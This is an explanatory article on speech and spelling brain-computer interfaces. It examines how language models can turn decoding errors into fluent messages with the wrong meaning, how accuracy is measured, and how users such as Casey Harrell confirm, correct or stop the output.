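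Word error rate gives every wrong, missing or added word the same weight. Suppose someone wants to say "I do not want the surgery", which has six words. If the output is "I do want the surgery", one word is missing and the error rate is 17%. If it is "I don't want the operation", the meaning is intact but the error rate is 50%. The first output scores better, although only that one could lead to an unwanted operation.

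A user's ratings can catch a decoding error that changes the meaning of a sentence, but only if the user judges meaning. If Harrell tried to say "I do not want the surgery" and the decoder produced "I do want the surgery", the output would count as "mostly correct" under his two-thirds rule, because five of the six words are right. He might well rate it as incorrect anyway, but the 92% figure doesn't show how many sentences kept most of their words and lost their meaning.

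Language models may make decoding errors harder to notice, because they tend to replace unlikely words with likely ones. A listener who hears a garbled sentence knows to ask again, but may not notice the errors in a fluent sentence with the same word error rate.

Word error rate also doesn't account for words that the system can't produce. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the 2024 paper on Harrell's first results, reported 99.6% accuracy with a vocabulary of 50 words on the first day and 90.2% with 125,000 words on the second. Accuracy was lower with the larger vocabulary, but that vocabulary is far more useful to someone who wants to hold a conversation.

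Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called open-vocabulary mutual information (OVMI):

OVMI = C × I

C is the coverage, the probability that the system's vocabulary includes a word the user wants to say. I is the average information, in bits, that the decoder conveys about a word in its vocabulary. In their example, a user might want to say any of 1,000 equally likely words. System A knows 50 of them and always decodes them correctly, while system B knows all 1,000 but is right only half the time. The results are:

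- System A: 0.05 × 5.64 ≈ 0.28 bits per word
- System B: 1 × 3.98 = 3.98 bits per word

System A has perfect accuracy, but B conveys 14 times as much information.

Jayalath and colleagues compared real systems by estimating how much of the information in everyday English words each could convey, using word frequencies from film and television subtitles. A 2023 implant system with a 50-word vocabulary reached 6.4%, and the version with 125,000 words reached 72.0%. Harrell's 2024 system reached 93.7%. Non-invasive systems that decoded words people were hearing scored between 0.3% and 3.6%.

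The result depends on what the user wants to talk about. The 2023 system with a 50-word vocabulary scores 6.4% when measured against words common in subtitles, and 40.4% when measured against words common in assistive communication. A small vocabulary may therefore be adequate for requesting care but almost useless for talking with friends.

OVMI makes systems easier to compare, but it doesn't measure whether the decoded sentence keeps the intended meaning. It scores words one at a time, without their context. Losing "not" lowers the score by relatively few bits because the word is so common, and an accurate paraphrase earns no credit. OVMI also doesn't separate the brain signal's contribution from the language model's. The score of a 50-word system from 2021 rose from 2.4% to 4.7% when its designers added a language model, without any improvement in the recording. Researchers would still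 need a noise control to check that the signal matters, and users' judgments to find out whether the sentences match what they meant.

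## How generation amplifies decoding errors

Suppose someone with ALS wants to write "I need my pills" on a P300 speller whose 6 × 6 grid lists the alphabet in order. The decoder finds the correct column for the P but picks one row too low, which gives a V.

A plain speller shows "I NEED MY VILLS". Only one of the 15 characters is wrong, so a carer can guess "pills" and ask. If the speller instead passes its text to a language model that can rewrite it freely, the model may well restore "pills". But if the carer has just brought in the post, a model with a transcript of the conversation might write "I need to pay my bills." The carer would then fetch the bills, and the user would go without the medicine.

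In a plain speller, the damage to a message is roughly proportional to the number of wrong letters. This no longer holds when a model writes whole sentences, because one wrong letter can make it produce a sentence on a different subject.

Rewriting also removes the visible signs of decoding errors. Suppose 20 of 100 messages contain an obvious typo, and the model repairs 15 of them but turns the other five into fluent false sentences. Measured accuracy would improve, because the number of flawed messages falls from 20 to five. But the carer could have seen all 20 typos, and cannot tell the five false sentences from the 95 true ones.

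A decoding error can also reverse the meaning of plain text, even when no language model is involved. T and W are in the same row of the letter grid, so one wrong column can turn "I AM NOT READY" into "I AM NOW READY".

A false sentence can also affect what comes after it. Casey Harrell's speech system passes recently decoded sentences to its language model as context, and according to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, it also shows them on the screen so that other people can follow the conversation. Suppose a system like this has just written "I need to pay my bills", and the user tries again to say "pills". The brain signal fits "pills" three times as well as "bills". In a neutral conversation, the model might also rate "pills" as three times as likely, which gives "pills" a probability of 9/10. With the false sentence in the context,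 the model might rate "bills" as five times as likely instead:

(3 × 1) / (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) = 3/8 ≈ 38%

A false sentence left in the context makes the system likely to repeat the mistake on the second attempt. Deleting the sentence would prevent this, provided the user notices it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in real conversations.

### How errors combine across stages

In a BAI like EEGChat, a message comes out right only if the decoder identifies the right keyword and the generator expands it faithfully. If each succeeds 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the share of correct messages is

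0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

When two components are each correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, 81% of messages are correct. That share would fall to 80% if the errors never occurred on the same message, and rise to 90% if they always did. With independent errors, adding a third stage of the same accuracy, such as transcribing the other person's question, would lower it to 73%.

This calculation assumes that the generator never rescues a wrong selection. That is realistic for keywords: if the decoder picks "Menu" instead of "Reserve", nothing tells the generator that the user wanted a table. Typed text is different because the intact letters give clues about the damaged ones. The share of correct messages is then

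p × f + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of messages that reach the model intact, f is the probability that the model preserves the meaning of an intact message, and r is the probability that it repairs a damaged one. With p = 0.6, f = 0.98 and r = 0.5, the model raises the share of correct messages from 60% to 79%, but the remaining 21%, which are incorrect, may now all be fluent.

With the same f and r, once over 96% of messages are decoded correctly, the model corrupts more correct messages than it repairs incorrect ones. When the decoder is very noisy, r falls because the model has few correct letters to work from. Free rewriting therefore helps most when the decoder is moderately accurate.

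### The intent-drift benchmark

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, who also analysed the P300 selections of people with ALS, measured how often language models change the meaning of damaged text. (*Intent drift* has another meaning in research on chatbots: *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* uses it for long dialogues that gradually depart from what the user asked for.) They gave text with simulated typing errors to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and collected 4.2 million outputs. Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026) summarises the results:

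| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages that drifted with no character errors | 2.2% |
| Messages that drifted with 40% character errors | 60.3% |
| Increase in the odds of drift per 10 percentage points of character errors | 2.30 times |
| Unfaithful outputs among those with a stated confidence of at least 90% | 28.4% |
| Messages that drifted under the best policy | 18.0 per 100 |
| Character errors at which fluent errors outnumbered rescues | 20 to 30% |

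The first two figures are for vocabulary from message banking, in which people with ALS who can still speak store phrases for later use.

The models changed the meaning of 2.2% of messages that had no errors, or about one in 45. Someone who sends 100 error-free messages a day would have about two altered. A simple precaution would be to skip rewriting whenever the decoder is confident and the text is already good English.

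If errors affect letters independently, a five-letter word has a 59% chance of arriving intact when 10% of letters are wrong, but only an 8% chance when 40% are wrong. Neither a model nor a person could reliably recover messages at the higher error rate. Worryingly, the models wrote a different message instead of leaving the text visibly broken.

The table's odds figure doesn't quite fit the first two rows. Starting from 2.2%, four 2.30-fold increases in the odds would give about 39%, well short of 60.3%. Either drift rose faster in some parts of the range, or the 2.30 covers a wider set of texts than the message-banking vocabulary.

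Drift was slightly more common in content critical to the message, with an odds ratio of 1.10. If 30% of ordinary content drifted, 32% of critical content would. The difference is small, but ideally critical content would drift less than ordinary content.

Deciding whether a meaning has changed is difficult. On a panel of 2,281 items, an ensemble of AI models agreed moderately with the consensus of human raters (kappa = 0.41). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the models and the human consensus each called about 31% of the outputs unfaithful, they would agree on 57% of the items by chance, and a kappa of 0.41 would mean they agreed on about 75%.

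Yesil Science also reports that an ensemble-based correction lowered the overall drift rate from 31.4% to 28.3%, and describes this as a failed attempt to fix the problem. The correction may instead have adjusted the measurement for mistakes by the AI raters. Either way, the percentages are less certain than one decimal place implies. But the drift rate rises much too steeply with character errors for disagreements between raters to explain the increase.

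### Rescues and fluent errors

The benchmark counts how often a model editing damaged text restores the intended message (a rescue) and how often it produces a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning (a fluent error). The rescue-to-error ratio fell below 1 once 20 to 30% of the characters were wrong.

A ratio of one rescue to one fluent error is too lenient a threshold for using a model, because an error can do more harm than a rescue does good. Correcting "VILLS" to "pills" saves the carer a moment's thought, but changing it to "bills" could make the user miss a dose of medicine. If a fluent error does ten times as much harm as a rescue does good, the model should be used only if rescues outnumber errors by more than ten to one.

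People can usually read text with few errors themselves, so many rescues of such text are only a convenience. A rescue would help more when the text has many errors, but the models mostly failed there. To measure a rescue's value, researchers could show the damaged text to human readers and let them ask a question when unsure. A rescue would count as full only if those readers failed to understand the message.

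### Confident and wrong

A model could warn the user if it could detect when it was guessing. The benchmark tested this by comparing each model's stated confidence with whether its output was faithful.

The stated confidence did carry information. Its AUROC was 0.83, which means that if one picks a faithful and an unfaithful output at random, the faithful one has the higher confidence 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the numbers themselves were badly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the outputs to which it assigns 90% confidence are right. Researchers measure departures from this by sorting outputs into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

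ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

ECE is the expected calibration error, n_b is the number of outputs in group b, and N is the total number of outputs. The benchmark's result was an ECE of 0.32, an average gap of 32 percentage points.

Of the outputs with at least 90% confidence, 71.6% were faithful. If a designer let the system speak without asking for confirmation at that threshold, expecting at most one error in ten outputs, almost three in ten would be unfaithful.

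Designers can partly correct the model's stated confidence by testing it on messages with known meanings and replacing a stated 90% with the accuracy they observe. This makes the number more accurate but doesn't help the model distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The correction may also fail when conditions change. A score adjusted on text with 10% character errors will probably be too high on a day when poorly positioned electrodes raise the error rate to 30%.

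A language model that sees only text also lacks the best evidence, which is the decoder's scores for every row and column of the grid. In the first example, the text contains a V, and both "pills" and "bills" are one letter away. Reading P as V takes one wrong row, while reading B as V takes a wrong row and a wrong column. Suppose the decoder therefore gives V a probability of 50%, P 45% and B 0.1%. The signal then favours "pills" over "bills" by 450 to 1. Even if the conversation about the post made "bills" 20 times as likely, "pills" would still have a probability of about 96%.

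If the benchmark's models received only the corrupted text, they could not have used this kind of information, so their drift rates may be higher than those of a system that does use it.

### Conservative editing and abstention

A conservative editing policy limits what the model may change. For example, a limit of one changed letter per word would allow "I need my bills" but not "I need to pay my bills", which adds two words. An abstention policy lets the model leave the text unchanged, or ask again, when the evidence is weak. Here it would leave "VILLS" on the screen, which is probably the best result possible from the text alone.

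Both approaches reduced drift in the benchmark, but 18 of 100 messages still drifted under the best policy. Neither approach can correct "I AM NOW READY", because the text contains no sign of an error. If the benchmark compared outputs only with the intended messages, it would count this message as drift even though the model had changed nothing.

The drift rate is also not enough to judge a policy that includes abstention, because a system that never outputs anything has a drift rate of zero. If 18 of 100 messages drifted and the model abstained on 40, 30% of the messages it output had drifted. If it abstained on only five, 19% had. Yesil Science does not report an abstention rate.

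The paper's conclusion that engineers "cannot simply program their way out of this" goes further than its results, which show only that certain policies were insufficient for certain models on simulated text. A policy with access to the decoder's probabilities might do considerably better, and the benchmark did not include proprietary models. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on an instruction such as "only fix obvious typos".

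*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, also recommends abstention and conservative defaults. It asks researchers to measure whether language models amplify or conceal errors, and to separate harmless failures from serious ones. Yang and colleagues argue that names, negation and unusual expressions most need protection, and that for these the interface has to keep a choice even when the language model gives it a low probability. An interface that edits conservatively could do this by asking the user before replacing a capitalised word or adding or removing "not".

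### How far the results apply to real decoders

Error rates in the benchmark's range occur in practice. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average character error rate of 29% for healthy volunteers who typed memorised sentences during magnetic brain scans. ChatBCI's volunteers selected the wrong key 22% of the time when they spelled letter by letter. Implants do much better. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes one that decodes attempted handwriting, with about 6% of characters wrong before a language model corrects them. Non-invasive systems therefore need correction most, but free rewriting is also most dangerous for them.

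Some decoders are worse than anything in the benchmark. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Spelling*, recorded EEG from 28 healthy people as they wrote single letters on a tablet. Their decoder's first guess was right 33% of the time, and its top three guesses included the correct letter 58% of the time. To show why an ordinary chatbot can't repair such output, they gave ChatGPT-4 a sentence in which more than half the letters were wrong. The correct sentence described a civilisation with an advanced understanding of nature, but ChatGPT-4's reply began "Time is the most precious thing in life".

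The raw text was gibberish, so a reader would have known to ask again. Part of the problem was the prompt, which instructed the model to guess the correct sentence with no option to decline.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment also shows a weakness of simulated typing errors. Their decoder's mistakes followed a pattern, and it confused M and N most often. They trained a smaller language model, BART, on text containing the decoder's typical errors, gradually increasing their number. In a test on story plots, this reduced the word error rate from 53.5% to 46.7%, which still left almost half the words wrong. A model trained on its decoder's typical errors can therefore make better corrections than one that treats every typo alike.

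The paper doesn't aim for exact reconstruction. It describes its results as "semantically plausible and communicatively usable", and accepts creative variations when the brain signal is very uncertain. This seems wrong for a communication aid, because that is when the system has the least basis for saying anything on the user's behalf. A sentence such as "I need to pay my bills" can be plausible even if the user meant something else.

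Other studies show language models reducing errors. *Connecting a P300 speller to a large language model* used existing P300 recordings to simulate text with characteristic spelling mistakes. A language model corrected them, more effectively when it could use the full sentence. The study suggests that spellers could go faster by accepting less accurate letters. This is reasonable if it adds only a few errors, but it deliberately moves the text toward the error rates at which the benchmark's models began to do more harm than good. *EEG-to-Voice Decoding of Spoken and Imagined speech Using Non-Invasive EEG* (2025) turned EEG into synthetic speech, transcribed it and let a language model make corrections "within a limited scope". Accuracy improved for both short and long utterances.

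In Gorenshtein and colleagues' study of real P300 selections, a language model's prior corrected an EEG decoding error in 4.4% of all selections. Yesil Science reports that the model's median share of the influence was 2.9%, compared with a mean of 8.6%, so it had little influence on most selections and much more on a few. The summary does not report how often the prior introduced an error when the EEG alone would have been right, so the 4.4% does not account for any harm the prior caused.

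These results don't contradict the benchmark. The language model in the P300 study could only shift the probabilities of single characters, while the models in the benchmark wrote the output. The studies also measure different things, and a system can get more words right on average yet produce fluent messages with the wrong meaning more often.

The same tension appears in research on implants. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) links language models to lower decoding error, but warns that generative ones can pull the output toward common phrases. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* raises the same concern, but argues that designers should weigh it against what speech decoders can currently do. This is fair because many decoders produce little usable text without a language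 model, so the practical choice is usually how much freedom to give the model.

The benchmark's largest gap is that it had no users. A real person would often notice "I need to pay my bills" and object, so fewer false messages would go uncorrected than the drift rates suggest. But someone who is tired, or whose only way to object is another unreliable selection, might not object. The benchmark measures how often a model creates a false message, and only a study with users can show how many of those messages do harm.

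### When corrected text retrains the decoder

A false correction can affect later conversations if the system learns from it. An implant's signals change over days as electrodes shift and neurons behave differently, so the decoder gradually becomes less accurate. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which users stop what they are doing and copy known sentences while the software retrains the decoder.

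Fan and colleagues developed a method called CORP that uses ordinary writing instead. After each sentence, it works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the brain activity into probabilities for each character.
2. An n-gram model finds likely sentences, and a large language model, GPT-2 XL, rescores them and picks the best.
3. The software treats this sentence as what the user meant to write. Engineers call it a pseudo-label because nobody has checked it.
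4. The software retrains the network to produce the pseudo-label from the same brain activity. It mixes in older recordings so that the network doesn't forget what it learned from them.

In symbols, normal recalibration looks for the network settings θ that minimise the difference L between the network's output for the brain activity x and the true text y:

minimise L(f_θ(x), y)

CORP replaces y with the corrected sentence ŷ. If ŷ is wrong, the network learns the mistake as if it were the truth.

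Participant T5, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, tested CORP over 403 days by copying sentences in attempted handwriting. The average word error rate was 26.5% without recalibration and 6.2% with it. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, and each update took around nine seconds, compared with 36 seconds to write a sentence. In a later analysis of the recordings with improved settings, CORP's error rate was 3.7%. Retraining on the true sentences would have given 2.1%, so the unchecked labels added only 1.6 percentage points of error.

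When the researchers retrained the network on its own uncorrected output, it got 19.2% of characters wrong, compared with 4.8% when they retrained it on output corrected by the language model. This is probably the best evidence that language models can make a BCI more faithful to its user, because both error rates measure the network's output before any language model changes it.

The same mechanism could train the network to make a consistent mistake. Suppose a user often writes to a friend called Anja, whose name is missing from the system's vocabulary, so the software writes "Anna" every time. Each update then trains the network to decode the user's attempted J as an N when it follows "An". After enough messages, the network might produce "Anna" by itself. Adding "Anja" to the vocabulary would then no longer fix the error, because the network's output would contain little evidence of the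 J.

The user also writes "just" and "enjoy", which the software labels correctly, and these words would limit the damage, as would the older recordings. The network might still learn an exception for this one name, since it takes neighbouring letters into account.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing letters at random in correct sentences. The network's error rate rose more slowly than the error rate of the labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out because most of the labels for each letter are still right. But with "Anja", every label for the name would be wrong in the same way. T5's sentences also came from a standard collection of published English, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal problems with the names and phrases of one person's private life.

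They expect label quality to matter less as implants improve and people use them more often. That is plausible for average accuracy, but better electrodes would not add a missing name to the vocabulary. *ALIGN* (2026) describes another source of correlated label errors. After a large change in the signal, the decoder makes so many errors that its pseudo-labels become systematically inaccurate, and retraining on them increases the errors.

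*Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) presents a lighter version of CORP for attempted speech. It makes only one update per sentence, in about 18 milliseconds, and needs no older recordings, so it is much easier to run on a home computer. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, leaving out the older recordings raised CORP's character error rate from 4.8% to 6.4%. Those recordings also keep correctly labelled letters in the decoder's training data.

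Yang and colleagues point out that Harrell's system, unlike CORP, updates its decoder on sentences he has confirmed as correct. This safeguard should keep the decoder from learning from a sentence with the wrong name in it, since he would presumably not confirm one. Background updates can still go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as software bugs. On day 412 after his operation, the researchers fixed a major bug in the calibration software, and accuracy in daily use improved immediately.

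Having the user copy a few known sentences every month could reveal a learned mistake, provided the sentences included the names and unusual words the user actually uses. Engineers would need to compare those sentences with the network's raw output, before the language model corrects it. If the raw output for "Anja" changed from "Anja" in January to "Anna" in June while other words stayed the same, the decoder would have learned the error from its own corrections.

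## How users confirm, correct and stop the output

A user can keep a false sentence from reaching anyone only if the system lets them reject it first. A system can let the user reject a sentence after they select an option, after the language model composes the sentence, or after the voice speaks it.

Asking users to confirm a keyword lets them catch decoding errors, but not errors the language model makes when it writes the sentence. Suppose a user wants to cancel a doctor's appointment and concentrates on the keyword "Appointment". The user can reject "Address" if the system decodes that instead. But even after the user correctly confirms "Appointment", the language model could write "I'd like to make an appointment." Only someone who sees or hears the finished sentence can notice that mistake.

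Checking each selection makes sense in a speller because the selected letter is the output. The speller in *Streamlining cVEP Paradigms* (2025) shows four flickering boxes. Three contain groups of letters, which the user narrows down in three steps, and the fourth is an "UNDO" button. If the fourth box also held letters, three steps could distinguish 64 characters instead of 27.

EEGChat's "Correction" command lets users correct a sentence after the voice has spoken it and the listener has heard it, just as a speaker might say "Sorry, I meant Tuesday." A late correction is good enough for most small talk, but it can't recall an email or reach a receptionist who has hung up.

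Showing the finished sentence before it is sent lets the user catch both decoding errors and expansion errors. Approving it takes an extra selection, which is a larger proportional increase when the sentence took fewer selections to write. Someone who needs ten selections to write a sentence with ChatBCI would need an eleventh to approve it, a 10% increase. An EEGChat user makes one selection per sentence, so an approval step would double the number of selections.

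### What a yes/no check achieves

Let p be the probability that a proposed message is right, and c the probability that the system correctly registers whether the user wants to accept or reject it. If the user rejects a message, the system starts again with a new selection. The system accepts a message with probability

A = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

The first term covers correct messages that the user accepts, and the second covers wrong messages that are accepted because the check fails. The share of accepted messages that are wrong is (1 − p)(1 − c)/A, and the average number of rounds is 1/A.

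A selection accuracy of 90% is realistic. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023) reports a median of 90.59% over three months for a man with ALS who used an implant to give six spoken commands. With p = 0.9, the results are:

| Accuracy of the yes/no check | Accepted messages that are wrong | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 10% | 1 |
| 70% | 4.5% | 1.52 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.16 |

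A check that is 95% accurate removes about 94% of the errors but requires 16% more rounds, and each round now includes a yes/no answer as well as a selection. If the check is only 70% accurate, then out of every 100 proposed messages it stops seven of the ten wrong ones but also rejects 27 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

By the same formula, checking the finished sentence leaves far fewer errors than checking the keyword. Suppose the language model also expands one keyword in ten into a sentence the user didn't mean. With a 95% accurate check on the keyword, about 10.5% of the spoken sentences would still be wrong, almost all because of the expansion. With the same check on the finished sentence, 1.2% would be wrong, and the user would need 1.28 rounds on average.

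That last figure assumes that the language model has a new chance of producing the right sentence in each round. If the model writes "I'd like to make an appointment" every time it receives "Appointment", rejecting the sentence will never produce a better one. After a "no", the system should offer a different sentence, ask what was wrong, or let the user edit the text.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors in the selection and the check are independent. They often aren't, because a tired user or a loose electrode affects both. Suppose someone has four good days for every bad one. Selections are 97.5% accurate on good days and 60% on bad days, and the yes/no check is 99% accurate on good days and 79% on bad days. The averages are still 90% for selections and 95% for the check. But on a bad day 15% of accepted messages are wrong, and across all days 3% are, five times as many as with independent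 errors.

A second signal, such as eye movement or a muscle twitch, would avoid much of this problem, but *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface* (2020) points out that many users can no longer produce one. A "backspace" option controlled by the main brain signal is subject to the same decoding errors. In a BCI that decodes imagined movements, designers could reserve one movement for "undo", but decoders can distinguish only a few, and adding another makes all of them harder to tell apart.

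Even a perfect signal doesn't help if the user misses the mistake. Suppose the system reads yes and no with 95% accuracy, but the user notices only half of the wrong sentences and tries to approve the rest. Then 5.5% of accepted messages are wrong, compared with 0.6% for a user who notices every error. Missed errors are a particular concern for people with aphasia. Reading the sentence aloud through an earphone, or showing a picture of a calendar with the appointment crossed out, might help some of them more than text alone.

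### Casey Harrell's correction screen

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how someone corrects a speech BCI. It describes how Casey Harrell and the researchers developed his controls over 22 months. At first, he had to repeat the whole sentence if a single word was wrong, which proved impractical.

Now, when he finishes speaking, he selects "Done" or waits six seconds. He can then rate the sentence as "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect", or select "Make corrections". The correction screen first shows other candidate sentences from the decoder. If none is right, he can replace a word with one of several suggestions from a language model. He can also insert or delete words, ask for new suggestions, or type a word on an on-screen keyboard. Afterwards, he can have the voice read the sentence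 aloud or paste it into a program on his computer.

A listener on the phone hears nothing until Harrell chooses to play the sentence, so he can check it first. People in the room can read the words on the screen as he speaks, before he has checked them. They can use the rating afterwards to judge whether to trust what they read.

The correction screen went through three main versions:

| Version | Ways to correct a sentence | Average time | Fully correct afterwards |
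|---|---|---|---|
| First | Choose another candidate sentence | 19 s | 40% |
| Second | Choose a sentence, or replace words on a separate screen | 34 s | 41% |
| Third | Do both on one screen, insert or delete words, refresh suggestions, or type | 62 s | 59% |

Peracha and colleagues conclude that Harrell found the third version worth the extra time. He kept using it, but the screen may not fully explain the higher success rate. According to the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, the researchers installed a more accurate decoder on day 602 after his operation and redesigned the correction screen on day 616, so the sentences he corrected on the new screen may have been easier to fix. The researchers had also told him how important corrections were, and he says he has since checked every sentence with a single mistake.

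Dividing the average correction time by the success rate gives 48 seconds of correcting for each fully correct sentence in the first version, 83 in the second and 105 in the third. One correction takes Harrell 62 seconds, in which he could say more than five new sentences of average length at his usual 56 words a minute.

Changing individual words accounted for 91.2% of successful corrections, and choosing another sentence for the other 8.8%. Choosing a sentence took 18 seconds, compared with 46 for changing words, but he used it for shorter sentences, which averaged nine words instead of 18. This is as one would expect, because a long sentence can go wrong in many ways and a short list of alternatives is less likely to include the right one. Most corrected sentences needed little editing, with an average of 1.33 changed words according to the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature Medicine*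 study.

Harrell used deletion more than any other editing tool, but typing a replacement worked best. When he typed, 76% of sentences ended up fully correct, compared with 65% when he added or deleted words or refreshed the suggestions. With a keyboard, a user can also enter names and unusual words that no list contains.

### When "mostly correct" is good enough

Harrell leaves most sentences that contain errors as they are. About 47% of his sentences had an error at first, and he fully corrected just over a quarter of those. Some of the others date from before he had a correction screen, but he also has good reasons for leaving errors alone.

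He told the researchers that he normally tries to fix a sentence that has one mistake. If a sentence is "completely hot garbage", he marks it as incorrect without opening the correction screen. In these sentences, the decoder has usually got the number of sounds wrong, so there is little left to edit. He estimates that he can almost always fix a word or two, but gets the whole sentence right only 30 to 40% of the time.

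His two-thirds threshold for "mostly correct" is often enough in conversation. Peracha and colleagues note that people can usually understand a sentence without every word being right, whereas a report or a written message may need to be exact. A listener can also ask what he meant. Anyone who read "very decision because you will see so many jokes", which he rated "mostly correct", would know that something was missing, but they couldn't tell from a fluent sentence alone that it had lost a "not".

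He turns off the rating step about three or four times a week, for less than 1% of his sentences by his own estimate. He does this either because he needs to move his wheelchair out of range of the eye tracker he uses to press the buttons, or because he wants to be able to talk very quickly in an emergency.

Skipping the check in an emergency is sensible because a wrong message usually does less harm than a late one when someone is there to ask a follow-up question. If Harrell is in pain and the screen shows "my log hurts", a carer will come over and work out that he means his leg. Spending a minute on the correction screen would leave him in pain for longer. The researchers also gave him a horn button to get people's attention, which works without a language model.

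### Eye tracking as a second channel

Harrell speaks through the implant but operates the BCI's screen with his eyes. He presses a button by looking at it for half a second to a second. The buttons are large, and the software shifts the tracked position of his gaze toward the centre of a nearby button to make it easier to select. Calibrating the eye tracker takes less than 30 seconds and is usually needed once a day.

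He has estimated that he presses the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time. If that is right, his check is far more reliable than the decoder. By the earlier formula, if a decoder gets 53% of sentences exactly right and the check is 99% accurate, only 0.9% of accepted sentences would be wrong, although the user would need almost two attempts per accepted sentence. But his estimate covers only whether he presses the button he intends. The researchers had no independent record of what he meant to say, so they could not measure how often he overlooked an error.

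A reliable check also gives him more freedom in how he speaks. Mouthing words silently tires him less than making sounds, but the decoder makes more errors. The *Peer Review File* explains that he chooses silent speech partly because he can correct the mistakes. For someone who uses the system for hours at a time, less fatigue may matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

Harrell could lose gaze as a second channel, because ALS can eventually affect eye movements. He can already operate the same buttons with a cursor that he controls by imagining hand movements. In a test on a grid of 36 large squares, he conveyed 2.59 bits per second with his gaze and 1.67 with the cursor. With 196 small squares, the cursor was faster, at 2.90 bits per second compared with 0.80 for gaze. The cursor is a workable replacement for gaze, and he already chooses it for small buttons on his computer.

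The cursor would give Harrell a less independent check, though. Its decoder is separate from the speech decoder, but both use the same electrodes, so a loose connector could garble a sentence and also keep him from rejecting it. If his controls stop working, a carer can operate the screen with an ordinary mouse, but Harrell would then depend on someone else to interpret what he wanted to correct.

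### Detecting mistakes from the brain's response

When people notice an error, their brain activity changes, even if they do nothing about it. EEG can detect this change, which is called an error-related potential. The review *Errare machinale est* (2014) describes how a BCI can use this signal. When the decoder misreads the user's intention and issues a wrong command, the user sees the result, a classifier detects the error-related potential, and the system blocks or reverses the command. The system can also use the signal to recalibrate the decoder so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake.

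Detecting error-related potentials would spare users the effort of pressing "undo". *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (2026) reports that spellers are the most common application and that detecting these potentials improves the performance of P300 spellers. *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex* (Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2025) reports that implants picked up related signals in the area that controls speech when a user saw or heard a mistake in the decoded output.

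In *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the brain activity that occurs when a cursor moves away from its target. The four participants had spinal cord injuries and moved the cursor with an implant. For all four, the classifier did better than always guessing "no error", the more common answer. The activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move off target, perhaps because participants could see that it was about to.

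When the classifier detected an error during live use, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30%. Gontier and colleagues chose to slow the cursor instead of stopping it so that users could still see what they were doing and correct it. All three people who tried this found the task easier, and two hit significantly more targets. The third already hit about 99% without help and had little room to improve, but that person's cursor took a straighter path.

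A false alarm in this design only slows the cursor for a moment. In a BAI, it could delete a correct sentence, so the detector has to be much more accurate. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of errors and wrongly reports an error after 20% of correct messages. If 90 of 100 messages are right, it stops eight of the ten wrong ones but also 18 right ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. Checking after every word would give each sentence more chances to set off a false alarm. Even if only 5% of correct words did so, 43% of perfectly decoded 11-word sentences would set off at least one. After an alarm, it would be safer for the system to pause and ask the user than to delete anything.

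It is also unclear how well error detection would work in conversation. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) note that researchers still know little about how context affects these signals, especially during multitasking. They had participants balance a ball on a board while controlling a cursor with imagined movements, and expected the extra task to weaken the error response. Someone using a BAI has to listen to another person, plan a reply and read the screen, which is probably at least as distracting.

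A more basic limit of error-related potentials as a safeguard against intent drift is that they appear only when the user notices that something is wrong. If a user reads "I'd like to make an appointment" and misses the mistake, there is no error response to detect. A detector can save the user a button press, but the user still has to check the output.

### Deciding when the system listens

Some unwanted messages begin when the user isn't trying to communicate. Harrell's decoder runs continuously and starts writing when it detects attempted speech. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported that false detections were rare. They became easier to find once Harrell used the system at home and sometimes fell asleep with it running.

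The *Peer Review File* compares 139,364 sentences from when the participant was alert with 3,714 "sentences" from when he was probably tired or asleep. On 37% of days, there were at least five "sentences" of the second kind. The researchers inferred his state mainly from the eye tracker, and counted him as tired or asleep if it had not detected his gaze for two minutes. Some of the 3,714 may therefore be real sentences from times when he had moved his chair out of range.

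For the same reason, stopping decoding whenever the user looks away would be a poor fix. It would prevent most of the nonsense during naps but could also silence Harrell when he has moved away from the eye tracker and still wants to talk. Instead, the researchers let him turn speech detection off with his eyes. This matters because a spoken "stop listening" command would depend on the decoder he was trying to stop. The researchers also added an animation that grows and shrinks when the system detects speech, so he can notice a false start early.

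Harrell's system also has a privacy mode, which puts a red border around the screen. While it is on, the system doesn't save brain recordings or decoded sentences for later analysis. It still decodes speech and displays the words, so a visitor could see an unwanted sentence unless Harrell turns off speech detection.

#### Inner speech and the imagined password

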